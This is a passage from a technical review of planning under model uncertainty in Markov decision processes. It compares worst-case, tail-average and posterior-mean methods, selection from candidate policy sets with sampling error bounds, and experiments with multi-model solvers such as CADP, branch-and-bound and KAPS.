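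| Planning method | Mean cost, 10 observations | Worst 5% of runs, 10 observations | Mean cost, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 82.6 | 94.1 | 64.3 |
| Posterior mean value, with learning | 70.1 | 85.7 | 64.2 |
| Nested average of the worst 20% | 66.0 | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| Nested average of the worst 5% | 67.5 | 75.7 | 65.2 |
| Worst case over a set of distributions | 79.4 | 81.6 | 65.2 |

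With ten observations, the nested methods did better than the worst-case method even in their worst runs. Surprisingly, they also had a lower mean cost than the method that minimises expected cost under the posterior. Minimising that expected cost exactly would give the lowest mean cost if the true model varied from run to run as the prior assumes. Lin and Zhou drew all their datasets from one true model, so the result may be specific to that model. With 1,000 observations, the nested methods had a mean cost about 1.6 per cent higher than the expected-cost method. Each nested plan took over 40 minutes to compute, compared with about one minute for the worst-case plan.

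### Breaking ties among worst-case policies

Several policies can share the best worst-case value but perform differently under every other model. Abate and colleagues give an example with two states, where the first state earns nothing and the second earns 1 per period. In the first state, one action moves to the second state with probability ξ and the other action does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and neither action leaves the first state, so every policy is worst-case optimal, even though the action with probability 2ξ is better for every other ξ.

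To exclude such poor choices, Abate and colleagues look for a worst-case optimal policy that is also "best-effort", meaning no other policy does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one. They prove that such a policy always exists when the rows for different states vary independently. Their algorithm first finds all worst-case optimal policies, then keeps those with the highest value in the best case. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values change as the transition probabilities move away from the extremes.

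In grid problems, the best-case step less than doubled the running time, and comparing rates of change instead added less than 10 per cent. The standard solver PRISM tended to return whichever worst-case optimal action came first in the problem file, so it returned the best-effort action in 21 to 90 per cent of states, depending on the order.

The rule applies only to exact ties. If the firm could sell its machine for exactly what running it is worth in the worse model, about 1.82, it would run the machine, because running is better in the other model. At a price of 1.83 it would sell, gaining about 0.01 in the worse model but giving up 8.17 in the other. Abate and colleagues suggest also considering policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case.

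They leave the use of a prior over the set to future work, but one can use a posterior to break ties by choosing the tied policy with the highest posterior mean value. If the posterior gives weight to every part of the set, that policy is best-effort, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher mean. However, it may be much harder to find.

### Does worst-case planning waste the posterior?

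Lin and Zhou argue that worst-case plans perform poorly in the most likely situations and cannot adapt to new data. Han and colleagues also call them overly conservative. The machine example supports this criticism. If the lower survival probability has a weight of 0.06, a 95 per cent credible set must include it, and the firm sells for 4 even though running the machine has a mean value of 9.51. At a weight of 0.04, the set can leave it out, and the firm runs the machine. The posterior thus affects the decision only by determining which models are in the set.

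Worst-case planning is useful because the posterior may be wrong. Derman and colleagues stress that real systems change, whereas a standard posterior assumes that the true model stays fixed. After long experience the posterior is narrow, so an agent that relies on it has little protection against a sudden change. Their method moves the centre of each row's uncertainty set as data arrive but keeps the radius fixed, so the agent never becomes fully certain.

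A credible set offers less protection of this kind, because it comes from the same posterior. In the earlier example, the unknown option pays with probability 0.45, but the list of models contains only 0.1 and 0.8. Once nearly all the posterior weight has moved to 0.8, the credible set contains only that value. A worst-case planner then makes the same mistake as one that maximises the mean, choosing the unknown option over a known one that pays 0.5.

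Tail averages make the amount of protection easier to judge. The average of the worst fraction f equals the lowest mean value that results from reweighting the models, if no model's weight may grow by more than a factor of 1/f. In the machine problem, the switching point of 0.68 therefore means that the firm should run the machine unless it thinks the true weight of the lower survival probability could be above 0.73 instead of 0.5. This is often easier to decide than how risk-averse to be.

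Reweighting cannot help when the true model has no weight, as with the option that pays with probability 0.45. A fixed radius can help, but it has to be large. To reject the unknown option, the planner's set must stretch from 0.8 to below 0.5, a distance of more than 0.6 on a scale whose maximum is 2. With a set that wide, the firm always takes the known option. On average, it then earns 0.05 more a round than the unknown option would give if that option pays with probability 0.45, but 0.3 less if the posterior is right. If those are the only two possibilities, the wide set has the higher expected reward only if the firm believes there is more than a 6/7 chance that the posterior is wrong.

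## The case for choosing from a small candidate set

Finding the best policy under a posterior is generally intractable, but scoring a given policy is easy. A memoryless policy's value in a given model is the solution of a set of linear equations, one for each state, and a computer can solve thousands of such sets. A planner can prepare a short list of policies by any convenient method, score each one under the posterior and use the best. How well this works depends mostly on which policies are on the list.

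### The procedure

1. Prepare a candidate set of K policies.
2. Draw n models independently from the posterior. If the posterior is a short list of weighted models, use the whole list instead.
3. Compute every candidate's value in every model.
4. Summarise each candidate's values by the chosen criterion, such as their mean, a percentile or a tail average, and choose the candidate with the best score.
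5. Draw a new set of models and score the winner again.

The same table of values works for any of these criteria. Computing the largest regret also requires the optimal value in each drawn model, which means solving one ordinary MDP per draw.

Some candidate policies, such as those with memory, are easier to simulate than to evaluate exactly. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) draws all the random numbers in advance and reuses them for every policy, so a policy is less likely to look better only because its simulated runs were luckier. In the procedure above, the planner would fix one drawn model and one string of random numbers for each run.

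The last step is necessary because the highest score is biased upward. Suppose two models are equally likely. Action A has a value of 10 in the first and -10 in the second, and action B has the reverse, so both have a posterior mean value of 0. In ten draws, one model usually comes up more often, and the action that does better in that model gets the higher score. The higher score averages about 2.5. With 1,000 draws, the bias is still 0.25.

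*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best candidate, and that estimate is correct on average. Since the selected candidate's true value cannot exceed the best candidate's, its estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options of equal value, whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The selected option's estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. Spacing the true values one standard deviation apart lowers this only to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 in the original article.

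A policy can have an inflated score and still be a good choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates the overestimate of the winner's value from the loss caused by picking the wrong option. With three equally good options, the overestimate is 0.85 and the loss is zero. Rescoring the chosen policy on fresh draws corrects the overestimate, but any loss from a wrong choice remains.

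Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. A posterior mean value already includes that adjustment for errors in the data, provided the prior is right. The remaining noise comes from using a finite number of draws, and the planner can make it as small as they like with more computation.

### Where the loss comes from

Write V for posterior mean value. The chosen policy's shortfall against the Bayes-optimal policy is a sum of three differences:

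V(Bayes-optimal) − V(chosen) = [V(Bayes-optimal) − V(best memoryless)] + [V(best memoryless) − V(best candidate)] + [V(best candidate) − V(chosen)]

The first bracket is the adaptation loss, which no memoryless policy can avoid. In the earlier problem with a known and an unknown option, this loss was at least 13 over 100 rounds. The second bracket is the coverage loss, which arises when the best memoryless policy is not on the list. The third is the selection loss, which arises when the chosen candidate looked best in the draws but is not the best on the list.

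Candidate policies can depend on history. In the same problem, the rule that tries the unknown option for ten rounds before settling on one option is simple enough to include in the candidate set and score by simulation. With it in the set, the coverage loss is negative and offsets most of the adaptation loss.

This sum does not include the error caused by a wrong prior or a wrong class of models, because every term in it is an average over the posterior. In the earlier example where the true payout probability is missing from the list of models, a planner who has become nearly certain of the wrong model chooses the unknown option. The planner has essentially no adaptation, coverage or selection loss, but earns less than it would from the known option.

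### How many draws the choice needs

Let W be the width of the range in which all values must lie. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its mean. For one candidate fixed in advance, the probability that its average over n draws is wrong by εW or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of K candidates is at most K times as large, which is the union bound. Setting the result equal to δ gives

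ε = √[ ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is then within εW of the true value. The chosen candidate's true value is at most εW below its estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the best candidate's estimate, which is at most εW below the best candidate's true value. The selection loss is therefore at most 2εW.

With 10 candidates, 1,000 draws and 95 per cent confidence, each estimate is off by at most 5.5 per cent of the value range, and the chosen policy is worse than the best candidate by at most 11 per cent of that range. With 10,000 draws, these bounds fall to 1.7 and 3.5 per cent. Estimating the chosen policy's value again with 1,000 fresh draws gives an error of at most 4.3 per cent of the range, because the bound then has to cover only one policy.

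The limit on selection loss depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. One of the drone-control problems that Engelen and colleagues study has 7⁹⁵ deterministic memoryless policies, too many for anyone to score. The table shows the limit for candidate sets of different sizes, as a share of the value range.

| Policies compared | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 3.5% |
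| 1,000 | 15% | 4.6% |
| 7⁹⁵ | 61% | 19% |

About 31,500 draws would be enough to compare all 7⁹⁵ policies as reliably as ten policies can be compared with 1,000 draws. The best memoryless policy is therefore hard to find because there are so many policies to search, not because the comparison needs too many draws.

The last row also applies to a planner who searches for good policies on the same draws used to score them. K must then count every policy the search could have returned, not just those it did return. Ng and Jordan replace this count with a measure of how varied the class of policies is, so their bound holds even for infinite classes, and it does not depend on the number of states. A simpler solution is to generate the candidates from one set of draws and score them on another.

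These limits are for the worst case of how values vary, and the real selection loss is often much smaller. All candidates are scored on the same draws, so an unusually favourable sample tends to raise every score. If no two of the ten candidates differ by more than a tenth of the range in any model, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the differences shows that 1,000 draws keep the selection loss within about 1 per cent of the range. Dependent draws can make the loss larger. Many programs sample a posterior by taking small steps from one model to the next, and 1,000 such draws may be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent ones.

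For a percentile, the same formula bounds the error in the probability of reaching a given value, rather than in the value. With ten candidates and 1,000 draws, if a policy appears to have a 90 per cent probability of reaching some value, the true probability is between about 84.5 and 95.5 per cent.

A sample can easily miss the worst model, but the planner can still bound the probability that a new model would be worse than the worst one drawn. If more than a fraction ε of the posterior were worse, all n draws must have missed that part, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten candidates and 1,000 draws, the planner can be 95 per cent confident that, whichever candidate it chooses, at most about 0.5 per cent of the posterior is worse than the worst draw. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2024) obtain a guarantee of this kind in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric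 Markov Decision Processes* for a policy optimised on the drawn models themselves. Their guarantee depends on how many of the draws would change the solution if removed. They also warn that policies with unlimited memory can overfit the drawn models and do worse on new ones.

None of these calculations limits the coverage loss. If all ten candidates are poor, more draws only identify the least poor one more reliably.

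### A policy that the candidates can miss

Suppose the decision-maker can run a test before choosing between A and B, which reduces the payoff by 1. The test moves the process to one of two new states, "result 1" if the first model is true and "result 2" if the second is. The decision-maker can then choose A or B, with the same payoffs as before. Testing, then choosing A after result 1 and B after result 2, earns 10 − 1 = 9 in both models.

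A decision-maker who knew the model would never run the test. The optimal policy is to take A at once in the first model and B at once in the second. Each of these policies has a posterior mean value of 0, so a candidate set containing only these two loses 9.

All of this loss is coverage loss, because the policy that tests is both memoryless and Bayes-optimal. It needs no memory because the state shows the test result. If the process instead returned to the starting state after showing the result, a memoryless policy could not use it. The same loss of 9 would then be adaptation loss, and only a candidate with memory could recover it.

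In this example, the right policy is easy to select once it is on the list. Even with only ten draws, A or B can beat a score of 9 only if all ten come from the same model, which has a probability of 0.2 per cent.

Posterior sampling misses the revealing action for the same reason in the earlier box problem and in a similar example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017). But an agent that keeps sampling in the tutorial's example at least rules out one wrong action at a time, which someone who commits to a candidate once cannot do.

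### Ways to generate candidates

To compare the sources of candidates, add a safe action to the example, available in every state, that pays 6 in both models.

One way to generate candidates is to sample models and find the optimal policy for each. This is fast, since each candidate requires solving one ordinary MDP. Engelen and colleagues use a systematic version in problems with two uncertain parameters. They divide each parameter's range into ten bins, find the optimal policy at the centre of each of the 100 resulting cells, and estimate every policy's regret in every cell. They then group policies with similar regrets and keep one from each group. In the example, however, every sampled model leads to either A or B. Sampling more models doesn't add the safe action or the test, because neither is optimal in any single model.

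In the mean model, A and B each give a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, so the safe action is best at the start. Solving the mean model therefore produces a compromise that solving the sampled models does not. It does not produce a policy that uses the test, because A and B are still even bets in the mean model after either result.

That last point depends on how the modeller fills in probabilities for states that a model never reaches. If the first model is true, the process never reaches "result 2", so the first model's probabilities for that state have no effect on any policy's value. If the modeller copies them from the second model, and likewise copies the second model's probabilities for "result 1" from the first, the mean model's optimal policy is to test first. Equivalent descriptions of the same problem can therefore produce different candidates.

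*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* presents a local search that starts from one policy and repeatedly improves it. For each state and time, the search computes the probability under each model that the current policy is in that state at that time. Working backwards from the last period, it then chooses the action with the highest value averaged across models, using those probabilities as weights. The policy's posterior mean value never falls, and the search ends when no change in a single state can improve it.

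The search gets stuck if it starts from the policy that takes the safe action everywhere. Testing first and then taking the safe action earns only 5, and changing the actions after the test has no effect because the policy never tests. Reaching the value of 9 requires changing the actions in several states at once. But if the starting policy tests with even a small probability, both result states have positive weight. The search then chooses A after result 1 and B after result 2, finds that testing is worth 9, and reaches the best policy in one pass. This is a reason to start the search from several policies, including randomised ones, although on one of the paper's benchmarks three different starts led to almost the same value.

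Candidate policies can come from experts. A doctor or an engineer may propose testing first without any calculation, since ordering a test before an uncertain treatment is common practice. The procedure can score such a rule as easily as any other. However, the candidate set is then limited to rules that people think of, and the experts may all overlook the same possibilities.

| Source of candidates | Best candidate in the example | Posterior mean value |
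|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies of sampled models | A or B | 0 |
| Mean model | Safe action | 6 |
| Local search from the safe action | Safe action | 6 |
| Local search from a policy that sometimes tests | Test, then act | 9 |
| Expert rules | Test, then act, if someone proposes it | 9 |

The planner can also look for informative actions directly. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, measure how much an action's outcome is expected to reveal about which action is best. In the example without the safe action, the test fully reveals the best action at a cost of 1. A planner could use this measure to find informative actions and, for each one, add a candidate policy that takes it first and then acts on the result. Tree search over belief states can also produce such candidates, given enough computing time.

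### When the choice is made

So far the decision-maker has chosen one candidate before the run and kept it throughout. In other settings the decision-maker chooses later, and that changes which candidates are useful.

Lutz and colleagues assume that the true model becomes known just before the run. For example, a rescue team trains for a few possible layouts of a disaster area, and an inspection on arrival shows which one is real. The team could work out the best plan then, but it has time to rehearse only a few plans in advance. The value of a candidate set is the average, over the posterior, of its best member's value in each model. In the test example, A and B together are worth 10 if the model becomes known first, although each is worth 0 to someone who must choose beforehand. Optimal policies of sampled models are therefore natural candidates here.

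An example from Engelen and colleagues shows how the two cases differ when there are many possible models. A device slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1, and setting c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². All values of p are equally likely. If the operator must choose a setting before learning p, the best choice is 0.5, which succeeds 91.7 per cent of the time, and having more settings available doesn't help. If the operator learns p first, three settings (0, 0.5 and 1) raise the success rate to 97.9 per cent, and five evenly spaced settings raise it to 99.5 per cent.

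Switching during operation falls between these cases, because the model stays unknown but results come in. Suppose the decision-maker faces the A-or-B problem 20 times under the same true model. The first attempt reveals which action is right, so switching between A and B earns 0 on average the first time and 10 each time after that. The table shows average earnings per run, without the safe action.

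| Candidate set | One choice before a single run | Choice after the model is known | Switching between 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |
| A, B and "test, then act" | 9 | 10 | 9.95 |

Repetition nearly removes the coverage loss, as long as the decision-maker can survive losing 10 on the first attempt.

Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, analyse switching without a posterior or any model. Their algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each policy's long-run average reward and runs the policy with the highest estimate. It stops a run early if the rewards fall clearly below what that policy's earlier results allow. The shortfall against the best candidate grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps T and does not depend on the number of states, but the separate coverage loss grows in proportion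 to T. With ten policies, rewards between 0 and 1 and favourable assumptions about the other constants, the bound becomes useful only after about 1.2 million steps, when it falls below T. The guarantee also requires the best candidate's long-run average reward to be the same from every starting state, so it does not cover problems where trying a bad candidate can do permanent damage.

A planner with a posterior can instead re-score the candidates from the current belief state before each action and follow the one with the highest score. If the scores are exact, this has at least as high a posterior mean value as committing to the best candidate at the start, because at each step the new winner is at least as good as continuing with the old one. In the first machine example, re-scoring "always run" and "always repair" each year has a value of at least 33.8, compared with 33.4 for the better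 of the two rules. In a single run of the test example, though, re-scoring A and B still earns 0, because neither provides any information before the decision is final.

The argument for re-scoring does not extend to people who switch between good policies as they please. A hiker who keeps changing between two good routes, for example, may never arrive. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, recommend a set of actions in each state and limit the total regret in every plausible model, whichever recommended actions the user takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 0.1 at every step adds up to 1. Song and Marrero prove that even finding a model in which the regret exceeds the limit is NP-hard when the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs.

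### When the substitute is sound

The case for making a single choice from a candidate set is clearest when the winner's fresh score is close to the average of the models' optimal values. Dimitrakakis noted that this average is an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal value, and *Cover Tree Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes estimating upper and lower bounds on that value from posterior draws. In the test example without the safe action, the upper bound is 10, so no policy can improve on the one worth 9 by more than 1. Apart from sampling error, the gap between the upper bound and the winner's score limits the combined adaptation, coverage and selection losses, however the planner found the candidates.

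A wide gap is inconclusive, as the earlier machine example showed, so the planner needs separate reasons to think each loss is small. Adaptation loss is small when the run is short, when the state records what the decision-maker has learned, or when evidence arrives too late to use, as with a machine whose first failure ends the process. Otherwise, the candidates should include policies with some memory. To improve coverage, the candidates should come from more than one source and include policies that gather information wherever an action can reveal something useful. Selection loss is the easiest to control, because the planner can keep drawing models until the remaining error is too small to matter.

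The choice should also remain good under a second reasonable prior. If the best candidate changes, more draws from the first posterior won't resolve the disagreement. The planner can score the same candidates under both posteriors with little extra computation and look for one that does nearly as well as the best candidate under each.

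## Simulation experiments with policies fixed in advance

Small constructed examples show that a planner can lose a great deal by using the mean model or a poor candidate set, but they do not show how much planners usually lose. Simulations on larger problems give some idea. In the experiments below, a planner chooses one policy or a short list of policies before the run, and researchers score that choice in models the planner might face.

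### Three planners on five problems

*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, by Xihong Su and Marek Petrik, compares three ways of computing a memoryless policy from a list of weighted models. The simplest is to solve the mean model. Weight-Select-Update (WSU) works backwards from the last period, as Dimitrakakis's method does, and uses the starting weights in every period. Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming (CADP) is the local search described in the previous section, started here from the WSU policy. Its weights on the models depend on the state and the period.

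The machine that survives each period with probability 0.5 or 1 shows the difference. Suppose the firm must run it for one period and, if it survives, then receives a single offer for it. The mean model values the surviving machine at 3.08. WSU averages its values in the two models, 1.82 and 10, with equal weights and gets 5.91. CADP accounts for a surviving machine being twice as likely to be durable as not, and gets the correct value of 7.27. If the offer is 5, a firm using the mean model would sell by mistake, and if it is 6.5, so would a firm using WSU.

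Su and Petrik drew one set of models from a posterior to compute the policies and a separate set to score them. Runs lasted 15 periods in the HIV treatment problem and 50 in the others. The oracle in the table is given the true model, so its score is the average of the models' optimal values.

| Problem | Mean model | WSU | CADP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 201 | 203 | 204 | 210 |
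| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 323 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 53 |
| Pest control, 1,000 test models | −704 | −542 | −361 | −168 |
| Pest control, 100 test models | −2,147 | −1,915 | −1,067 | −882 |

CADP's improvement over the mean model estimates the gain from using the full posterior instead of its mean. This estimate may be too low because CADP does not always find the best memoryless policy. The gap between CADP and the oracle includes any shortfall from that best policy, the gain from adapting, and the gain from knowing the true model.

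CADP gained nothing over the mean model in inventory or HIV treatment. In inventory, no policy of any kind could add more than 9, which is under 3 per cent. In HIV treatment, the remaining gap of 11 is a fifth of the oracle's score, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gap a policy that learns could close.

In the smaller pest-control problem, CADP recovered 1,080 of the 1,265 points between the mean model and the oracle, so adapting could add at most about 185. WSU accounts for only 232 of the points recovered, and the other 848 came from updating the weights, that is, treating the current state as evidence about the model. An average over 100 test models is noisy, and the standard error of CADP's score is about 200, but all the planners faced the same test models and ranked in the same order in the version with 1,000 test models.

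Scoring a policy on separate draws can show that it fits its training models too closely. It can't show that the posterior is wrong, because the training and test models both come from that posterior. A planner whose list of models leaves out the true one could easily pass this test. The full posterior mattered a lot only in pest control, but researchers picked these few problems, so the results can't show how often it matters.

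Su and Petrik also ran planners that can use memory. On RiverSwim, a problem designed to test exploration, a general-purpose tree search for POMDPs scored 58, compared with 204 for CADP. The Bayes-optimal policy has at least as high a posterior mean value as any memoryless policy, so the tree search scored low because it failed to find a near-optimal policy. Another approximate solver, QMDP, scored 190 after almost 12 hours, while CADP took 17 seconds. Neither POMDP solver finished within 15 hours on the inventory or pest control problems.

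A learner based on posterior sampling beat CADP on the inventory problem, with an average of 327 to CADP's 323. Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4, so this is weak evidence that learning helped.

### Exact search for a memoryless policy

CADP stops when no change in a single state improves the policy, so its score doesn't show how good the best memoryless policy is. For small problems, branch-and-bound can find that policy, or one provably close to it. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, developed a version for finite horizons:

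1. Let every model use its own optimal policy. The average of their values is an upper bound on what one shared policy can earn.
2. Pick a state and period, and create one branch for each action available there. Within a branch, all models must take that action but can still choose freely elsewhere.
3. Solve each model again under this restriction. The new average is an upper bound for every policy in the branch.
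4. Discard the branch if its bound is below the value of the best complete policy found so far. Otherwise, fix another action and continue.

In the earlier example with actions A and B, a safe action and a test, the first upper bound is 10, because it allows A under one model and B under the other. Fixing the first action lowers the bound to 0 for A or B, 6 for the safe action and 9 for the test. The policy that tests and then acts on the result earns exactly 9, so the search can discard the other three branches.

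Steimle and colleagues tried the method on 480 versions of a machine maintenance problem, with four or eight states, four or eight periods and up to 20 models. Within five minutes per version, it found a policy provably within 1 per cent of the optimum for 409 of them. Integer programming, which uses a general-purpose solver on the whole problem, did so for 50. The hardest cases had eight periods and 20 very different models. In one of these, the search stopped with a gap of 40 per cent between the value of its best policy and the upper bound.

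Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, in *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes*, extended the method to policies that do not depend on time. The extended method solved all 270 of their maintenance problems, which had ten states, four actions and up to 100 models, while integer programming solved 37. However, each of these problems has only about a million deterministic policies. On randomly generated problems with 20 states and four actions, the extended method solved 26 out of 30 within five minutes. With 50 or more states it solved none, and the average remaining gap was between 7 and 16 per cent.

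Extra states therefore slow this search more than extra models do. The opposite seemed to hold for the hidden-model solvers that Chadès and colleagues timed, which look for policies with memory. A memoryless policy is a table with one entry per state, however many models there are, but a policy that learns must respond to changing weights on every model.

### Randomising as a substitute for memory

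Branch-and-bound considers only deterministic policies, which can reduce the value achieved when the policy is not allowed to depend on time. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) gives an example. A gambler pays 1 for every period in a casino, and in each period either plays or leaves for good. A win pays 10 in the next period and ends the game, while a loss leaves the gambler in the casino. The game either always pays or never pays, with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.99.

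Leaving at once is worth −1 (the paper prints 1, but its formula gives −1). Always playing is worth −45.55, because a gambler in the bad casino never leaves. Playing with probability 0.69 each period is worth 1.34, because the gambler often wins in the good casino and soon leaves the bad one. A gambler with memory would do better by playing once and leaving after a loss, which is worth 3.46. Compared with leaving at once, randomising gains about half as much as memory would.

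Valdettaro and Faisal search over randomised policies directly, starting from a slightly randomised version of the mean model's policy. At each step they draw new models from the posterior, calculate how the policy's average value would respond to a small change in each action probability, and adjust the probabilities to raise that value. Drawing new models at every step keeps the policy from fitting one particular sample. The search can still stop at a local optimum.

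### How much data makes the mean model good enough

Valdettaro and Faisal tested this search on random problems with five states and five actions. They drew the true transition probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution and gave the planner between one and ten observations of every state-action pair. They ran the chosen policies in the true model, using 250 true models at each data size.

With few observations, the policy found by gradient search did better than the mean model's policy, both under the posterior and in the true models. With more data the advantage disappeared, and the mean model's policy sometimes had a slightly higher posterior mean value. In those cases the search must have stopped short of the optimum, because the search space included the mean model's policy. Valdettaro and Faisal suggest scoring both policies under the posterior and keeping the better one.

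They also tried a version of the backward induction that Dimitrakakis proposed. It did worse than the gradient search except when data were plentiful. Dimitrakakis's formula required about 10¹⁴ draws from the posterior for their gridworld problems, and they used 32,768, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method would do with enough computation.

Steimle and colleagues found a similar pattern in machine maintenance. They drew the rows of each model from Dirichlet distributions with a common mean and parameters summing to 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. A sum of 10 corresponds roughly to ten observations of each row. The gain from using all the models instead of their mean could be large at sums of 0.1 and 1, but was small at 10 and 100. Knowing the true model could still bring a considerable gain at the larger sums. This fits the earlier result that the mean model's bias shrinks faster than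 the spread of a policy's value as data accumulate.

Both experiments suggest that about ten observations per row can be enough for the mean model. However, both give every row the same amount of data, so they can't show how well the mean model does when some actions are rarely tried, as is common in real records.

The maintenance runs in this comparison also lasted only four periods, which favoured the mean model because there was little opportunity to reuse a row. In pest control, where the mean model did badly, runs lasted 50 periods. Steimle and colleagues caution that their results may depend on the transition probabilities and rewards of the maintenance problem.

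The random problems also give an advantage to a planner whose prior matches the flat distribution the true models are drawn from, especially when each row has so few observations that the prior strongly influences the choice of policy.

### Keeping the best of the single-model policies

The simplest set of candidates contains the optimal policy for each model on a short list. Lutz and colleagues compared the best policy in this set with the result of an exact search called KAPS, scoring each policy by its largest regret across the models. KAPS searches for a single policy by fixing actions one at a time, as branch-and-bound does for averages. It discards a branch when the actions fixed so far already guarantee too much regret in some model.

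Each method had five minutes on each of 13 problems. KAPS found the lowest regret of any method on 11 of them and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. On nine problems, it also proved that no deterministic memoryless policy does better. The table shows the largest regret for seven of the problems, and lower is better.

| Problem | States | Mean model's policy | Best single-model policy | Lowest regret found |
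|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 18 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Maintenance, small | 6 | 580 | 555 | 555 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 6 × 6 | 36 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Cliff Walking | 35 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Disaster Rescue, small | 32 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Taxi | 501 | 35.4 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

The best single-model policy matched the lowest regret in five of the 13 problems, but most of these ties are weak evidence about uncertain transitions. Three of the five are maintenance problems in which the models differ only in the cost of repairs and replacements. The fourth is the 4 × 4 version of Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole. Every method had a regret of 1.00 there, which is about as bad as possible because reaching the goal earns 1. The fifth is power management, where most of the other methods also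 matched the lowest regret.

In the other eight problems the heuristic scored its candidates exactly, so its shortfall was entirely coverage loss. In Taxi, where the models differ in the weather, the reliability of passengers and the rewards, its regret was 70 per cent above the lowest found, and in Cliff Walking it was 85 per cent above.

The mean model's policy had lower maximum regret than the best single-model policy in four of these eight problems, so it is worth adding to the list, but it never eliminated the gap. A single bad model can determine the maximum regret. The gap might be smaller in posterior mean value, because there a bad model counts only in proportion to its weight.

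KAPS solved Taxi, which has 501 states, in 197 seconds, while the search that Ahluwalia and colleagues used solved none of the random problems with 50 states. The two searches are designed for different goals, but the structure of the problems probably matters too. In Taxi, each move affects only a few features of the state, whereas in a random problem any action can lead to almost any state. Results on random problems may therefore overstate how hard practical problems are to solve.

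### Preparing more than one policy

If the true model becomes known just before the run, a planner can prepare several policies and use the most suitable one. KAPS handles this case by dividing the models into k groups and finding the policy that minimizes the largest regret in each group. It searches over both groupings and policies.

In every problem that Lutz and colleagues tested this way, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most. Two policies eliminated regret in power management and in the 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, even though the Frozen Lake list contains seven layouts of holes and any single policy fails almost completely in at least one of them.

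In the earlier example from Engelen and colleagues, a device slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. This example helps explain why the first few policies matter most. The largest regret is 1/4 with the single setting 0.5, 1/16 with settings of 0, 0.5 and 1, and 1/64 with five evenly spaced settings from 0 to 1. Regret depends on the square of the distance from p to the nearest setting, so each time the largest distance is halved, the largest regret falls by three quarters of what remained, which is a smaller amount each time.

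The largest regret depends on where the settings are placed as well as on how many there are. Two settings at 0.25 and 0.75 also keep it to 1/16, because every value of p is within 0.25 of one of them. An operator who can choose these two values therefore doesn't need the third setting in the original example.

Engelen and colleagues built larger sets of policies for a data centre with uncertain cooling and for drones flying in uncertain wind. They used the method described in the previous section, which groups the optimal policies of 100 parameter cells by their regrets across all cells. From each group they kept the policy with the most typical regret profile. The table shows the largest regret of each set over 1,000 randomly drawn parameter settings, averaged over three repetitions.

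| Policies in the set | Data centre | Largest drone problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.28 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 1.79 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

In the drone problem, wind makes the low route dangerous and sudden losses of altitude make the high route dangerous, so the better route depends on which hazard is worse. The large drop at two policies occurs because a single policy has to commit to one route in advance, and adding a second allows both routes to be covered.

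The drop may be partly due to how Engelen and colleagues chose the single policy. They kept the candidate with the most typical regret profile rather than the one with the lowest regret, so another candidate might have scored better than 14.28. They also calculate that the best single candidate for the data centre has a largest regret of 41.5. This is higher than the 14.28 in the table, which is for a policy from the same list, because it comes from a more pessimistic estimate for whole cells. The difference between the two numbers therefore doesn't measure the benefit of preparing several policies.

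The sampled regrets are too low if the worst parameter setting lies between the draws. The upper limit on total discounted costs in the data-centre problem is 2,080, which assumes the worst possible state and action in every period. Even the single policy's regret is small compared with this limit, but that assumption makes the limit a poor benchmark for ordinary operation.

### Finding the right policy during operation

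Each regret in the table is for the policy in the set that is best under the true parameters. Engelen and colleagues also tested whether an operator could find that policy by trial and error. In each trial, the operator runs one policy for 100 steps from the same starting state and records the total reward. To choose the next policy, the operator uses a standard rule, UCB, which adds a margin for uncertainty to each policy's average reward, and picks the policy with the highest sum. The researchers repeated the test for 90 hidden parameter settings.

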